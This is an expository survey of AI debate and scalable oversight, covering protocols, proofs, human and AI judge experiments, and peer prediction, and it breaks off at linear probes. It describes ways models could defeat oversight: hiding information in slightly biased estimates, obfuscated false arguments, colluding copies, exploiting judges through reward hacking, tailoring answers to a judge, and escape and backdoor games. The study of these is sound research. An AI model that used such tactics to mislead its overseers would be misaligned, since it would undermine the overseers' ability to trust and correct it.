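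When a question is too hard for both debaters, the judge should reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it. It is difficult to decide how much justification to require, because if the judge is too easily persuaded, a debater could win on any question by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

### How little the judge has to check

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows how far debate could extend a judge's reach. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model may propose a solution, H can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. Debate adds an opponent's reply, then a reply to that, and so on.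 Alice is right if she has a winning line whatever Bob does:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here q is the question, Alice chooses x₀ and x₂, and Bob chooses x₁. The formula means that Alice can make a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she can make a further statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. With optimal play and a polynomial number of statements, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

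Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. She says four for 0 to 7, which is right, and three for 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. Two splits later, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge has only had to check her addition and whether 15 is prime. The same game for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 splits.

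In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a debate the judge must read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation, and Bob names one step that he disputes. The judge reads the number of that step, its two inputs and Alice's result. For a computation of s steps, that is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Human judges would have to read more, because stating a disputed step in ordinary language takes more than a few bits.

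Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob had to know how many primes each half of the range contained to pick the false half each time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, for a narrower set of problems, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this protocol with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Some steps of the review require human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has clear flaws. Alice carries out the review and writes down every step, including her predictions of what a human expert would say when judgment is required. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the review is,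 and the honest debater does little more work than the review itself requires.

In exchange, Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which may take many more steps than the model needs to reach the answer. If the model needs a million steps and the human version needs the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion.

### Arguments that neither debater can fault

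With recursive debate, the debaters would not have to write everything out. As in the prime-counting game, Alice divides her claim into a few large subclaims, Bob disputes one, and Alice divides that one further. This works if Bob can tell which subclaim is false.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the claim is false, perhaps because he reached the right answer another way, but if he picks a subclaim to challenge at random, he has a 99% chance of picking a true one and losing. If Alice can divide each subclaim into 100 more in the same way, his chance of reaching the mistake falls to 1 in 10,000.

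The judge can't side with Bob just because he says the long argument contains an error he can't locate, since a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. If the argument is flawed, only one of its 100 subclaims is false, so the judge would have to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from cryptography. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To identify the false subclaim, Bob would have to find a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able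 to do that efficiently. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she needs almost no computation to construct her lie.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. They don't expect the prime-number case to cause trouble, because an honest debater might convince the judge that proving the fast test correct is much easier than finding factors. The judge would then have a reason to trust the proof and distrust the list of intervals. They worry more about arguments without such an obvious difference in difficulty, which they encountered in debates between people.

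Dishonest debaters in those experiments had other tactics as well, and the researchers changed the rules to counter them:

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers | Debaters state explicit claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can move the debate to which answer the claims support |
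| Using an ambiguous phrase and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know where the debate went next |
| Raising the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes |

The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscation. For every physics question they studied, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string, they could build a false argument that looked like an honest one. To do this, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer can rely on several plausible false statements without knowing which of its statements are false.

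Honest arguments were also long. One already had about 30 subclaims when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement among its smallest subclaims was between almost 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. These examples show that obfuscation isn't limited to cryptography, but they come from one subject and don't establish how often it would succeed between trained models.

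Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, developers can trust only arguments that are small or robust. A robust argument stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 30 of the argument's 100 steps are wrong. If the conclusion is false, checking ten steps at random will find a wrong one at least 97% of the time.

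Much of what experts know doesn't come with an argument of either kind. A physicist may be 90% sure of an answer because she has solved many similar problems, but be unable to justify it to a layperson in steps that are each easy to check. Models also learn by generalizing from data, and debate is poorly suited to verifying knowledge gained that way. Barnes and Christiano think developers who need such knowledge may have to trust what the model has learned from its training data, which is the bet developers make when they use elicitation.

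### Prover-estimator debate

In recursive debate, Bob has to know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues relieve him of this in their new protocol by asking him only for probabilities. Alice, now called the prover, has to find an estimate that is wrong:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
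3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. Once the subclaims are small enough, a human judges the last one directly.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's estimates are inconsistent and she predicted the direction:

$$\text{reward} = \text{stake} \times a \times (\text{new estimate} - \text{old estimate})$$

The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The new estimate for a claim is the probability implied by Bob's answers about its subclaims. If Bob first gave the claim 0.9 and his later answers imply 0.5, Alice gains 0.4 times the stake for having said "too high". She would have lost the same amount for saying "too low". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, the human's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the new estimate.

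An honest Alice can win because Bob is eventually penalized for lying. If he gives a true claim a low probability, he must either contradict himself in a later round or keep lying until the human rules against him. The stakes rise each round, so this loss outweighs anything he gained earlier. If Bob is also honest, Alice still keeps a small reward from the start of the debate for giving an answer that agrees with his first estimate.

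Suppose Alice tries the argument with 100 subclaims again. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every subclaim a 99% chance of being true while implying that the whole claim is false. Alice picks one for a human to check and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so her average gain is (0.99 × 0.01) − (0.01 × 0.99) = 0. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". She can gain on average only if her predictions of where the flaw is are more accurate than Bob's probabilities.

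Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If an argument has d levels of subclaims and ρ measures how fragile it is, an honest Alice with a suitable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not too much more computing power than her can hold her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 60% of the time can therefore earn only about 60% of that amount against this Bob. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors later found the error and fixed it by changing the definition of a suitable argument.

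### Which arguments are stable enough

A suitable argument has to meet two conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small ρ means that slight doubts about the subclaims only slightly affect the conclusion. The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies are favourable. The majority disappears if 10 of those 40 turn out to be flawed. If those 10 were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being flawed, and the conclusion would be certain to change. Since 1 = 4 × 0.25, ρ is 4.

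An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims to hold is far less stable. If one random subclaim is false, each has a 1% chance of being the false one, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d. With three levels of subclaims (d = 3), that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug example and a million for the fragile argument. The fragile argument also has a million smallest subclaims, so debate is no more efficient than checking them at random.

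An honest Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is fragile. The protocol can't distinguish her from a dishonest prover with an obfuscated argument, so it lets Bob defeat both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, since fragile arguments make debate less useful but don't make lying a winning strategy.

Stable arguments are most likely for questions that depend on many overlapping pieces of evidence, such as many questions in empirical science and law, and some about software. For example, a programmer can use many tests to support the claim that a change works as intended, so no single test decides the matter. Mathematical proofs are the clearest exception, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts by computer in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and using debate for the rest.

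An argument that a million lines of code are secure is more like a proof than a drug review, because one exploitable flaw makes the code insecure. The same is true of an argument for a plan in which every step has to work. Developers could debate a weaker claim, such as that attacks of a certain kind usually fail, but a stable argument for that claim wouldn't show that the code is secure. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for alignment have stable arguments, or whether a different protocol could work without them.

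The stability condition helps most when an argument has many subclaims and none of them matters much, but the proof's upper bound on Bob's compute grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor alone is about a billion. Real models may well need less compute than the bound to estimate probabilities, but the proof doesn't yet describe a training run that anyone could afford.

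### What the proofs take for granted

**The argument requires reliable judgment on the smallest steps.** Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal models of debate define a correct answer by human judgment. An error that every judge makes therefore counts as the truth. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, training judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Voting won't help when all the judges share a bias, and a dishonest debater would gain by steering the debate towards points where they do.

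Random mistakes also matter if the judge has to make many checks. Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a single model and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. Adding checks makes the person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose a claim has one flaw among 100 requirements. The person would need 298 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. If the person gets each check right 99% of the time, a true claim would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. Debate can avoid this by leaving just one step to check, but then a single mistake can decide the debate.

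**Training that reaches good play.** The theorems describe the best strategies, but developers have to hope that training finds something close to them. Irving and colleagues point to Go, where programs became superhuman through self-play, although Go has an exact rule for deciding who has won and a debate ends with a human opinion. For prover-estimator debate, the proof that a good Bob exists uses a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so developers can't run it to build him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

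The proof also assumes that Bob's strategy can draw on Alice's abilities, which is reasonable if they are two copies of one model but not if Alice knows much more than Bob. Even if training succeeds, the guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

The argument that an honest debater should win applies to questions that people can break down. Human reasoning and a model's calculations are both computations, so *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* infers from a standard assumption in computer science that people could in principle carry out whatever the model does with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. But that increase can still make an argument far too long to produce. The model may also rely on concepts for which people have no equivalent, as in protein folding, and then it may be unable to identify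 which part of a human-readable argument is wrong.

### Honest debaters with other aims

The proofs also assume that debaters care only about winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater that pursues a second aim without giving up its chance of winning. A debater can usually choose among several true arguments that would win. In a debate over a faulty program, for example, it might have two decisive criticisms, one of which also makes the judge distrust a competitor's software. If it always chooses that one, every statement it makes is true and the judge reaches the right verdict, but it has also lowered the judge's opinion of the competitor's software, which the debate was not about.

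Holland and colleagues show this mathematically for a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates the probability of each step in a computation. If Bob objects to an estimate, the judge compares it with a sample of human judgments and rules against Alice only if the difference exceeds a tolerance. For a computation that isn't very sensitive to small errors, the tolerance might be 1/600. Within this tolerance, Alice can convey a hidden yes-or-no fact by making all her estimates slightly too high for "yes" or slightly too low for "no". Each estimate reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

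As a partial remedy, they also propose that the debaters and the judge look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This gives Alice less room to hide information, but it makes more work for the judge and doesn't guarantee that a transcript contains none. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list information hidden in subclaims as an unsolved problem.

The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show that trained debaters would behave this way, or that a person would notice or be influenced by a bias of 1/600. A slanted choice of true arguments is the more realistic danger. Irving and colleagues propose that judges punish misleading behaviour once an opponent exposes it. But if both debaters are copies of the same model, they may share an unwanted aim, which would give neither much reason to expose the other's misleading behaviour.

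## What debate experiments show about honesty's advantage

The theorems about debate describe ideal debaters and judges who make few mistakes, while experiments use real debaters and judges, mostly in short debates on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The experiments measure honesty's advantage indirectly, by checking whether judges pick the right answer more often after a debate than before it. If they do, the side arguing for the truth was probably more convincing.

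### Putting the judge at a disadvantage

Nobody has superhuman debaters to test, so researchers give ordinary debaters some other advantage over the judge. Usually they hide a text from the judge. In experiments with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, the debaters can read the passage and quote from it, while the judge sees only the question, the possible answers and the debate. Researchers can also use a stronger model for the debaters than for the judge, or give only the debaters tools or room to reason.

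The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Consultancy resembles RLHF in that nobody argues the other side, so comparing it with debate shows how much the opponent helps. But a persuasive consultant can make judges less accurate than they would be with no help, so debate also has to beat that second baseline.

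Debate didn't help in the earliest of these experiments, such as *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges also did better when the researchers optimized the debaters to be persuasive.

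These gains depended heavily on the hidden text. A judge who can't see a story has little information, so a verified quotation from it may settle the question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also tested tasks without a hidden text. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it must change their existing beliefs. The early successes are therefore good evidence that debate can convey facts to a judge, but much weaker evidence that it helps a judge follow reasoning that would otherwise be too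 hard.

### Measuring what judges believed beforehand

Carro and colleagues, who hid no text, wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. One pair was about US policy in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. In the false one, it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

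Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. The copy defending the false statement also had to defend a false general picture, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In each round, the copies wrote their turns without seeing what the other was writing. In the first round, the copy defending the true statement cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976, while the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

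A judge may answer correctly after a debate because they already knew the answer. To control for this, the researchers first asked participants which general picture they believed, then which of the two specific statements they believed, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. They kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, dropping some responses at random if necessary. Participants then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Comparing the answers before and after shows how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled.

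The researchers ran five experiments with people, recruiting about 690 participants and keeping 507 after exclusions. In three of the experiments each person judged alone:

| Human judges | Accuracy before → after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.4% | 58 → 68 |
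| Debate, then a different question on the same subject (89 people) | 50.6% → 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% | 53 → 57 |

The 16-point gain from debate was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). However, the false statements were plausible enough that people began below 50%, and they ended at only 57.6%. If all 92 had tossed a coin, they would have had about a one in eleven chance of doing at least that well. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, about nine points, could also easily be chance in groups of this size.

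The direction of the switches is better evidence. After a debate, 19 people had moved from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 had moved the other way. After a consultancy, 16 had moved to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did without making them more accurate, so a developer who relied on raters' confidence would have preferred the worse method.

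People who started with a false general belief gained the most from debate, going from 20% to 44% correct. Most of them were still wrong afterward, and the change within this group alone was not statistically significant. The third experiment tested whether people had learned something about the subject or only about the statement under debate. It was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%.

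### More than one human judge

Combining several judges' votes helped more than letting the judges talk. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The groups existed only in the analysis, which reused judgments from the other experiments, so the results don't independently confirm that debate works.

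In another experiment, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Confidence was more useful before the discussion. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or higher immediately after the debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Developers could train on only these confident verdicts, but they would have to discard the rest.

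The study doesn't test the hardest case in the theory, where a dishonest debater defeats an honest one with long, obfuscated arguments, because its debates had only three turns of 100 words. The debaters were told to win but weren't trained to, and the dishonest one may have had a harder job because it had to defend a whole false picture of the subject. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them, and one of their "true" general beliefs, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is debatable.

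It is also unclear whether the human gain came from better reasoning. A participant who learns from the debate that Concorde flew passengers has received a fact, like a judge who reads a quotation from a hidden story. But here no one had verified the debaters' facts, so judges had to decide which debater to believe, which makes the result a somewhat better test of whether honesty has an advantage.

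### The same debates with AI judges

The researchers then ran more than 40 experiments in which weaker AI models judged the debates. The models first answered without any instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
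| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's sharp decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly after a consultancy (76.6%) as after a debate.

Since most of the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers also told them to hold a true or false general belief, so that about half would start out wrong. In this setup, debate significantly improved overall accuracy for GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not for the other three larger models.

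In debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, but neither change was significant. Consultancy had the opposite effect. It lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with a false one, as if the model partly deferred to whoever was advising it.

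Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than smaller ones. When the judges were copies of one model and discussed the case, those in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often (25.8%) than wrong ones (17.7%), though this difference could be due to chance. Panels of seven built from different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy. Copies of one model share its biases, so adding more provides little independent evidence. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using different models.

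### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Researchers often use a weak model in place of a human judge because it costs less. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from models, but only 507 from people. Their results give reason to doubt that a weak model's performance as a judge predicts how people would do, because the models failed for reasons that don't apply to people in the same way.

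The debates were about facts that had probably appeared in the judges' training data, so the larger models had little left to learn. To create ignorant judges, the researchers had to tell a model to believe something false, which is different from not knowing. They instructed it to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. A model that doesn't change its mind may be following the first instruction rather than failing to see which debater is right.

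The small models' verdicts also depended on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Most of their decline after debates came from cases where the argument for the true statement came second. This decline has little to do with whether lies are harder to defend than the truth, since the same arguments won or lost depending on their order. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, so the problem isn't common to all AI judges.

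The success or failure of a debate experiment with AI judges is therefore weak evidence about whether debate would work with people. Developers could use models to screen many versions of a protocol cheaply, then test the promising ones on people. The human results are also an imperfect guide to the future, because the participants were laypeople judging simple factual claims, not engineers judging a million lines of code.

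Results with AI judges are direct evidence about how debate would work in training, because people can't read as many debates as training a large model requires, and AI judges would probably have to decide most of them. The early reports on such training are mixed. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as judge and saw accuracy on math problems rise, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that models trained with debate less often earned a high score without doing what the developers wanted (reward hacking) than models given standard training on feedback from an AI model. Even if reading a single debate doesn't make a judge more accurate, the judge may still provide a useful training signal, as long as it favors the truth slightly more often than not and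 the debaters don't find its weaknesses first.

### Truth or conviction

In most debate experiments, researchers count a model as lying when they have told it to defend a false answer. But lying normally also requires the speaker to believe the answer is false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated what a model believes from what is true by using questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

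The researchers asked four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions, five times each, and counted each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145. The models debated these questions against each other, sometimes arguing for their beliefs and sometimes against them, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

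The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment shows at most an advantage for conviction rather than truth, and conviction would help a debater who is sincerely wrong just as much. Debate would then reveal what the debaters believe and, like perfect elicitation, would be only as accurate as those beliefs.

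Alternatively, the judge may have favored debaters who defended their own views because it shared those views, rather than because of truth or conviction. The judge had instructions to be objective but no assigned beliefs, and a model trained on similar text may share many of the debaters' opinions. Another of the study's findings fits this explanation. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments without judging a whole debate, it rated those that went against the writer's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. If the better arguments were losing, something other than their quality was influencing the judge. Testing judges known to disagree with the debaters would help distinguish the two explanations.

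The study also casts doubt on the hope that debaters will choose to defend what they believe. Before some debates, the researchers described to a model a judge whose character conflicted with its beliefs, then let it pick a side. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge. Models tended to pick the side that would suit the judge. If training rewards winning, debaters have a reason to do the same with human judges, and both might then defend a popular falsehood. Speaking second also gave debaters a significant advantage when they took turns, so later experiments had both write at the same time and presented each debate in both orders.

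### Oversight as the gap grows

All these experiments use debaters only somewhat ahead of the judge, whereas debate would matter most with a large gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap. They had many pairs of models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to get past it, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

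$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

The overseer wins half its games against an opponent with an equal rating and one in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two replies is better. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once play is perfect.

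| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a flaw planted in a program | Attackers improve much faster than auditors | 10.0% |
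| Wargames | A monitor keeps a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the AI barely does | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the fitted curves, not observed results. They assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time give 64% overall. The estimates use whichever number of steps works best, but they still fall as the gap between the trusted model and the target grows.

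At a gap of 400 points, debate's success rate is 51.7%. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so this rate means the judge has almost no useful information about which side is right. Debate seems to do far better than the other games only because a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins.

The effects of greater capability are more encouraging in debate. More capable debaters were no better at deceiving the judge, presumably because a stronger liar also faced a stronger opponent. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions. In Backdoor Code, however, attackers gained much more from greater ability than auditors did. This was because stronger models more often managed to write a flaw that worked, not because they were better at hiding it.

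Engels and colleagues warn that the games are simple, that the models were deceptive only because a prompt told them to be, and that errors in a real chain of oversight might depend on each other. The numbers are too uncertain to use as forecasts. The finding that the effect of a capability gap varies with the task is more reliable, and it means developers need to measure that effect for each method.

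### A method that works better with a larger gap

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, report the opposite trend for a method called peer prediction, which economists developed to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Several strong models answer the same question. A weak model, which the researchers call the expert, never has to say which answer is right. It only estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after seeing another's. The model whose answer it saw, the source s, earns

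$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

where A_s is the source's answer and A_t is the answer of the other model, the target. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.1. If reading the source's answer raises this to 0.4, the source earns log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the source loses about 0.7. Each model takes both roles with each of the others, and its scores add up. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help others predict even the wrong answers to it, while a misleading answer makes prediction harder.

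Answering honestly is provably the best strategy for each participant if the others are honest too and all share the same background assumptions. If their assumptions differ, the result still holds approximately for a large and varied enough group.

They also tested the score as a training signal. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

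In a further test, the participants were copies of one model, some instructed to answer honestly and others to deceive. The researchers measured how well the scores distinguished the honest copies from the deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also held for a model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

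Qiu and colleagues explain this with the example of a juror who has to predict what a defendant will say and can listen to an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant and the informant can work out the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference. A much weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony greatly improves the prediction and false testimony greatly worsens it. This makes it easier to detect the difference between honest and false testimony.

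The trend has exceptions. In one set of comparisons, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 81% of questions, even though the participants were about a fifth of its size. How well the method works also depends on the subject. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy across areas of mathematics (0.80), almost not at all across the humanities (0.02), and negatively for general knowledge (−0.56).

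### Why a larger gap can hurt or help

The two findings are compatible because the weak model does a different task in each. The auditor in Backdoor Code has to find the flaw itself, so the attacker can exploit anything the auditor doesn't understand. The expert in peer prediction only has to judge whether one strong model's answer helps predict another's, and the other strong models supply the ability the expert lacks. When Qiu and colleagues had a weak model judge answers directly, a larger capability gap made the judge easier to deceive, much as Engels and colleagues would predict.

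The studies also measured different things. Engels's team estimated how often an overseer would defeat an opponent who was trying to win. In most of the peer-prediction tests, the deceptive models were following an instruction to mislead, not trying to earn a high score. The training experiment is a stronger test because its model did learn to raise its score, but it covered only one small model, which the researchers had made deceptive beforehand.

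Peer prediction's main weakness is that it depends on honest peers. The proofs cover only a participant who deceives alone. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. Honest answers fared better with a much smaller expert, but the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

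Models trained on the same data by the same company could easily deceive in the same way without coordinating. If they all became human simulators, each one's answers would strongly predict the others', and the scores would not reveal the deception. Internal coherence maximization has the same problem within a single model, since it also relies on answers that predict one another.

Debate depends less on honest peers because its rules give each debater a reason to expose the other, even if neither cares about the truth. But a human or AI judge must understand what the debaters expose, which is harder when the gap between judge and debaters is large. Developers could use both debate and the peer-based method on the same questions and look more closely where the answers differ. Matching answers would be less informative if the debaters and peers were all copies of one model.

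## When a model's internals can be read

Copies of one model can share a blind spot or an unwanted aim, and comparing what they say won't reveal it. Interpretability researchers look at the model's activations instead of its answers. This pays off only if the model is legible, and legibility makes three separate demands:

- Findability: the model represents the concept in a form that some tool can pick out.
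- Matching: what the tool picks out is the concept researchers take it for, and not something that usually accompanies it.
- Transfer: the match still holds in situations unlike those in which researchers established it.

A probe for unsafe code could fail in three ways. It may be unable to separate the activations for flawed programs from those for sound ones. It may pick up the wrong feature, such as how careless the code looks. Or it may track flaws in code written by people but stop working on a million lines written by a model.

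### Linear probes

A linear probe takes h, the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer, and returns a probability:

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

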